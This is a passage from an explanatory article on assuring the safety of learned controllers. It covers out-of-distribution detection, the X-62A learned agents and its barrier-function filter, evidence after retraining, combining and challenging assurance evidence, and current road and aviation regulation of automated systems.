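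Such scores rank the detectors but aren't error rates. They also depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, there will be more than 100 false alarms for every correct alarm.

Detection can also be slow. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but even the strongest detector had a trade-off between accuracy and delay for changes in the lander's physics. These changes are also the most likely to make a fallback fail.

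Some detectors guarantee a maximum rate of missed alarms. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), the user chooses this maximum, and the program sets its threshold using 50 simulated flights that became unsafe. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum. With 50 examples, the lowest rate such a method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, unless it always raises the alarm. The guarantee also assumes that real unsafe flights resemble the simulated ones.

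Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such detectors as only one part of monitoring, which should also cover the sensors, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs. TaxiNet's guard checks the network's internal activity instead, but it still missed many wrong headings.

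### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how learned agents from several developers began to fly it in December 2022. In September 2023 an agent flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

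The aircraft had several layers of protection that didn't depend on the agents:

- The original flight computer stayed in place and ran alongside the test system, as Calspan (2022), a contractor on the project, explained.
- The test system could use only part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues note that this leaves the safety pilot room to recover.
- Automatic "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.
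- Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time.

The team added the agents without changing the safety trips, which had been proven in the late 1990s. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" in an interview with The Air Current, but said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The flights showed that learned agents could fly an aircraft with these protections through dynamic manoeuvres without an accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots never had to take control from the agents during the build-up flights, and Kohler says the same of the dogfights.

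The absence of takeovers is much weaker evidence about the agents themselves. Even if all 21 flights had tested the same software, a record without takeovers would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a takeover rate above 13%. In fact, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The agents' early training simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe, though the developers added them before the live flights. DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but found some differences from simulation.

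The programme didn't prove the agents safe either. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Pentagon update that describes the team's tests of safety compliance as coming "in advance of formal verification methods". The outcome of the dogfights is classified.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative adversaries. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in one recent experiment.

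The X-62A has also carried a barrier-function filter called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested it in September 2024 with a human pilot who tried to break the safety limits (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Guardrails continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and mixes more of it into the pilot's commands as the safety margin shrinks. The filter completed all 14 test points, and in the altitude test the aircraft stayed between its floor and ceiling.

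In the model behind Guardrails, the g-force can't overshoot the commanded value, so limiting the command guarantees that the g-force stays within its limit. The real aircraft still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. This did no harm, but it shows that a guarantee proved for the model may not hold exactly for the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier placed a related filter over a learned controller, but only in simulation.

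The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft in the next decade. They will have no safety pilot on board, so the part of the X-62A's safety argument that depends on one can't apply to them.

### What survives retraining

The X-62A team could update an agent and fly it again within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues", according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). This was reasonable because the safety argument for the flights depended on the trips and the pilots, which the update didn't change. A safety argument based on the policy's own test results would need new results after each update.

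Other evidence can be sorted in the same way, by asking whether it depends on the policy's weights:

| Evidence | After the policy is retrained |
|---|---|
| Hazards and safety requirements | Keep if the use is the same, but look for hazards from new behaviour |
| Proof of a shield, monitor or fallback | Keep if the hardware and timing are the same and the new policy still meets the proof's assumptions |
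| Comparison of the simulator with reality | Keep for the situations compared, and extend it if the new policy reaches others |
| Calculated probability of failure | Repeat, because the new policy produces a different Markov chain |
| Test results and service record | Repeat, or justify why the old results still apply |
| Trials with doctors or operators | Repeat if the policy's typical errors or the interface have changed |
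| Explanations of the policy | Repeat |
| Checks of rounding and installed code | Repeat with the new weights |

Regression testing checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. It should compare the two versions scenario by scenario, including scenarios not used in retraining. Suppose the old policy fails in 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one in 80. The new policy may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 30. In that case, the overall improvement is probably real, since the difference of 20 is about 2.2 standard errors (√(50 + 30) ≈ 8.9). But if some of the 30 new failures involve wheelchair users at curb ramps, the operator may have good reason to reject the update.

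The most dangerous updates may be those that seem too small to need new evidence. Boeing changed what MCAS could do on the 737 MAX without repeating its safety assessments. Changing the processor or software library can also alter a controller's behaviour even if its weights stay the same, as the backdoored digit networks showed.

### Recalls and incident reports

A safety recall usually means that some claim in the assurance case was false. Besides repairing the software, the manufacturer has to find out which premise failed and whether other claims rest on the same evidence. For example, if a simulator had no closed freeway ramps, its results on roadworks in city streets are also worth rechecking.

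The claim that a repair works needs its own evidence. Waymo updated its software after the construction-zone incidents of spring 2026. Its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, though not necessarily for the same reason.

Operators can detect problems before a recall by treating every activation of a monitor as a small incident report. Suppose the fallback in a fleet of delivery robots has long averaged five takeovers per 1,000 hours, but takes over 12 times in the first 1,000 hours after an update. If the true rate were still five, the chance of 12 or more takeovers would be about 0.5%. The operator could then withdraw the update and examine the 12 recordings before anyone was hurt. A drop in takeovers is harder to interpret, since it can also occur when an update makes the monitor less sensitive. Operators can test for this by replaying old recordings that should trigger the monitor.

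## How the evidence is combined, challenged and accepted

The assurance case for a delivery robot might contain a proof about its emergency brake, a calculated probability of collision, trials with wheelchair users, and a log of every time the fallback took over. Engineers can't average these, because they measure different things, but they can use one piece of evidence to support an assumption that another relies on. The proof assumes a rate of deceleration, which engineers can measure on wet ground. The calculation assumes how often the camera misses a pedestrian, which they can count in labelled photographs of the campus. They can then use the log to check whether either assumption has stopped being true.

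Whoever decides whether the robot may operate will also want to know how much confidence the whole case deserves. Putting a percentage on each piece and multiplying them can mislead.

### Shared assumptions

Suppose an engineer is 95% confident in each of the six premises. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six premises are true is 0.95⁶, or 74%. The chance is lowest, at 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%, if no two premises are false together, and highest, at 95%, if all six are only ever false together. An engineer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can claim only 70%, so the safe rule for claims that must all be true is to add up the doubts.

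Multiplying overstates the confidence by at most four points here. The error can be much larger when several pieces of evidence support the same claim, because the engineer then multiplies the chances that each one missed a problem.

Suppose two teams test a robot on the same simulator. There is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out whatever would make the robot dangerous, such as the way wheelchair users approach a curb ramp. In that case a dangerous robot passes every simulated test. If the simulator is adequate, each test campaign still has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous robot. The chance that a dangerous robot passes one campaign is therefore

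0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Squaring this gives 3.6% for two campaigns. But the simulator is either adequate for both or inadequate for both, so the correct figure is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109,

which is three times as high. The table adds a short street trial that would catch a dangerous robot only half the time, whatever the simulator leaves out.

| Tests passed | Chance that a dangerous robot passes, by multiplication | Correct chance |
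|---|---|---|
| One simulated campaign | 19% | 19% |
| Two simulated campaigns | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Three simulated campaigns | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| Two simulated campaigns and the street trial | 1.8% | 5.5% |

No number of simulated campaigns can bring the chance below 10%. The street trial is a weaker test than either campaign, but it halves the remaining risk because it doesn't share the simulator's omission. The two teams that tested the goods vehicle had the same problem because they used the same simulator. Even two different simulators can share an error if their makers relied on the same crash records.

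These percentages are invented, and in a real case somebody would have to guess them. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods of calculating confidence. They showed that the methods can give implausible results and found little evidence that safety engineers could rely on them. A rough calculation can still help a team choose its next test. In this example, the street trial is a better choice than a third simulated campaign if the chance that the simulator is inadequate is above about 0.8%.

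### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020, partly to make the doubts in an assurance case easier to find. Under Assurance 2.0, writers replace the inductive steps of a typical case with deductive ones wherever they can. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Writers state anything else the deduction needs as a side claim, which a reviewer can question.

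Writers build the argument from five kinds of step. In the robot's case they might be:

- Concretion: "acceptably safe" becomes "strikes a pedestrian on at most one mission in 10,000". The side claim is that this captures what people mean by safe.
- Substitution: a result about the simulated robot becomes a result about the real one. The side claim is that the two behave alike where it matters.
- Decomposition: the claim splits into one claim per hazard. The side claim is that no hazard is missing.
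- Calculation: several probabilities give a total. The side claim is that the formula suits the way the risks are related.
- Evidence incorporation: "the robot stopped in all 300 trials" becomes "the robot stops for pedestrians". The side claim is that the trials were representative.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want writers to ask how likely each test result would have been if the claim were false. Even repeated passes provide almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous robot would pass the test too.

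One standard for accepting an assurance case is that it should be indefeasible, meaning that no realistic new information would change the decision. Reviewers test this by raising defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. A defeater may contradict a claim, break the link between a claim and its support, or discredit the evidence. The writers of the case can refute the defeater, change the system or the claim, or keep the defeater as a residual doubt. Somebody must then judge how likely each residual doubt is to be true, how much harm would follow, and whether many small doubts add up to a large one.

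### A doubt about rain

Suppose the operator claims that the robot strikes a pedestrian on at most one mission in 10,000. Model checking gives a rate of one in 20,000, using the detection network's 0.5% miss rate for pedestrians in test photographs.

1. A reviewer notices that the team took all its photographs in dry weather. The reviewer attaches a defeater to the side claim that the photographs represent the conditions of use. Until someone answers it, the calculated figure doesn't support the claim.
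2. The team photographs 600 pedestrians in the rain, and the network misses 12 of them. That is 2%, or four times the dry rate, so the doubt was justified.
3. The operator removes rain from the operational design domain and fits a sensor that sends the robot home when rain starts.
4. The reviewer objects that rain can start in the middle of a mission. Weather records suggest that this will happen on one mission in 200. If the risk is four times as high for the whole of such a mission, the average is 0.995 × 1/20,000 + 0.005 × 4/20,000, or about one in 19,700. If the true miss rate in rain were 3.5%, about the highest that the 12 misses allow, it would be one in 19,400.
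5. The reviewer then points out that this calculation only makes the camera worse, whereas rain also affects the brakes. Tests on wet paving show that the robot needs twice the distance to stop. The team programs it to slow to 70% of its normal speed when the sensor detects rain, which restores the original stopping distance.
6. The sensor may not notice fine drizzle, and the team has no figures for this. The operator's safety manager accepts this residual doubt in writing for six months, on condition that staff compare the sensor's log with a weather station every week.

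The claim still holds as originally worded, but the robot now has a new sensor, a lower speed in the wet and a smaller domain.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

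Her description fits the Nimrod case well. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many it had left that way.

Independent reviewers of a safety case need time, access to the evidence, and a duty to look for faults. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading the reports. An authority could test reviewers by planting known errors in a practice safety case and counting how many they find.

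Defeaters are a more direct answer to Leveson, because they make looking for faults part of the job and leave a record of it. A reader can check which doubts changed the design, and might reasonably distrust a case in which every doubt turned out to be groundless. But a team may record only the doubts it already knows how to answer, and there is little controlled evidence that recording defeaters helps people find more faults. Defeaters probably work best when people outside the team raise them, just as a separate team writes the verification plan in AMLAS-RL. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also helps by listing many hazards and pitfalls for the case to address.

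Confirmation bias also affects other methods of certification, since an engineer who works through the 71 objectives of DO-178C can see what they hope to see. Even an assurance case with many defeaters comes from a company that wants approval, so someone with no stake in approval should make the final decision.

### Rules for road vehicles

The EU's regulation 2022/1426 is in force and covers driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The European Commission lets the manufacturer define the operational design domain and set the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer must then show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A large overall reduction in injuries, such as Waymo's, therefore can't make up for a higher risk beside roadworks.

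Some of the requirements are precise. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least v/(2b) + 0.25 seconds. Here v is the relative speed, b is the braking deceleration, set at 6 m/s² for a car with belted passengers, and the 0.25 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a relative speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions", but on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car would need 2.33 seconds to avoid the collision by braking alone. The manufacturer has to find another solution, such as anticipating the cut-in, steering around the other vehicle or excluding such roads from the domain.

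Manufacturers must compare their simulator with physical tests and estimate the uncertainty in its results, but the regulation sets no confidence level. Simulation can't be the only evidence. The authority conducts or witnesses a minimum set of tests, including roadworks marked by signs and cones if the vehicle is meant to handle them. It also introduces faults into the system's components to see how the vehicle reacts. Each recorded event must identify the software version. Manufacturers must estimate rounding errors in the simulator, but not in the network in the car. To check that the vehicle remains safe in use, the regulation requires an audited safety management system and in-service reports.

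The UN rules are newer and leave more to the safety case. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries put into effect through their own laws. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the two cover everything from cars whose driver must be ready to take over to cars that never need a driver.

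The UN forum adopted both in June 2026, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough governments object within six months of being notified, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. In January 2026, the US regulator NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules.

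The UNECE framework for fully autonomous vehicles requires a system to be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver, but it doesn't automatically allow driverless vehicles on public roads (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers need a safety case, tests to support it, an audited safety management system and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the working group said that the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers themselves therefore have to justify how many tests are enough.

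Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which is still in draft. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and the government must monitor how approved vehicles perform against them.

### Rules for aviation

Europe has no binding rules yet for approving learned components in aviation. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and systems that assist people or work under their oversight (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

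A policy trained by reinforcement learning isn't in that list. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue is a draft, and its consultation closed on 12 August. Even the previous issue, from 2024, was only a first set of objectives, which EASA said were not definitive guidance.

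EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, which touch on all six premises. They cover the intended function and its limits, whether the data are representative, how well the model generalises, whether the human role is realistic, and how the operator will detect deterioration in service. EASA's description of AI assurance also includes configuration control, which tracks which version is in use. Applicants still have to propose their own performance measures and show that the results are good enough.

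EASA also told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and wouldn't allow certified systems to keep learning in operation. The EU's road regulation is more permissive about learning in operation, since it only requires manufacturers to document how a continuously learning system processes its data. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share decisions with people.

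| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Premises they ask evidence for | Left mostly to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Requirement, model, implementation and persistence; estimates for simulation results; people through hazard analysis | Acceptance criteria, statistical confidence, measured performance of remote staff |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Agreed; No. 185 not yet in force, No. 26 needs national laws | Requirement, model, implementation and persistence | Estimates and people, which the safety case must cover without a fixed pass mark |
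| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | All six | Performance measures and thresholds |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | All six, extended to reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Performance measures and thresholds |
| Britain's safety principles | Draft, under an Act already passed | Requirement and persistence | The other four, unless the final principles or later regulations cover them |

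None of these authorities uses the six premises, so the table involves some judgement.

### Explainability and human oversight

The authorities disagree most about explainability. The draft British principles have no separate principle for it. EASA treats it as one of its main themes but asks only for a level of explanation that suits the situation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation.

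The EU's road regulation requires the manufacturer to list all input variables and describe how each affects the vehicle's behaviour, but not to explain individual decisions. Such a description is easy to give for a speed sensor, but it isn't clear what would count as one for a camera.

Britain's choice is defensible because people have often accepted explanations that didn't help them find a fault. A general duty to be explainable might produce many plausible explanations but little extra safety. Even without a principle about explanations, an authority can require the logs and software copies that accident investigators need.

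EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and expects evidence about training, alerts, and whether people can override the system and recover from its errors. The pilots' association goes further and wants people to remain the only decision-makers.

In the EU's road regulation, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive the vehicle. The hazard analysis must include mistakes and misunderstandings by remote operators, like the wrong answer given about the school bus in Austin. The authority must also check critical scenarios, and the regulation gives an absent remote operator as an example. But the regulation doesn't set a maximum error rate for remote staff or a maximum waiting time for their answers. A long queue for answers delayed Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

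### Approval that continues on the road

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that approval under the EU's road regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how automated vehicles behave. Regulators restrict where the vehicles may operate, test the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and leave the rest to road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public the subjects of an experiment with no fixed end.

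The regulation's own figures support his argument. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years. Unless the manufacturer already has a large fleet elsewhere, most of that evidence can only come after approval.

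The argument for approving the vehicles and then monitoring them is that no test before approval could show whether they are safe enough, so the alternative is to keep them off the road indefinitely. That would also lead to deaths if they are safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury record suggests they can be. Regulators already monitor aircraft and medicines after approval because earlier tests can't fully establish their safety either.

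The EU also limits how many people a mistake could affect. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. The Commission is lifting this limit first for automated valet parking, where the maximum speed is 30 km/h and the vehicle must avoid hitting anyone or anything in its path. It is sensible to start with the easiest conditions and expand as evidence accumulates, because some doubts cannot be resolved in advance.

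Whether it works depends on what the monitoring detects. Manufacturers must report a "critical occurrence" without delay, but the definition requires a collision. If a car drove through a closed lane without hitting anyone, the incident wouldn't qualify, even though the road workers there never agreed to take part in the experiment. The authority would hear of it within a month if the manufacturer classified it as driving outside the operational design domain, or changed the software to fix a significant new risk. Otherwise it might appear only as part of a total in the annual report.

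Authorities could reduce this problem by deciding before approval which events would trigger a suspension of the service. For example, they could require manufacturers to report each entry into a closed lane within a day of its happening, and to stop motorway driving after the second entry. California had no such rule for Waymo, and nearly six months passed between the first reported entries there and the state's ban.
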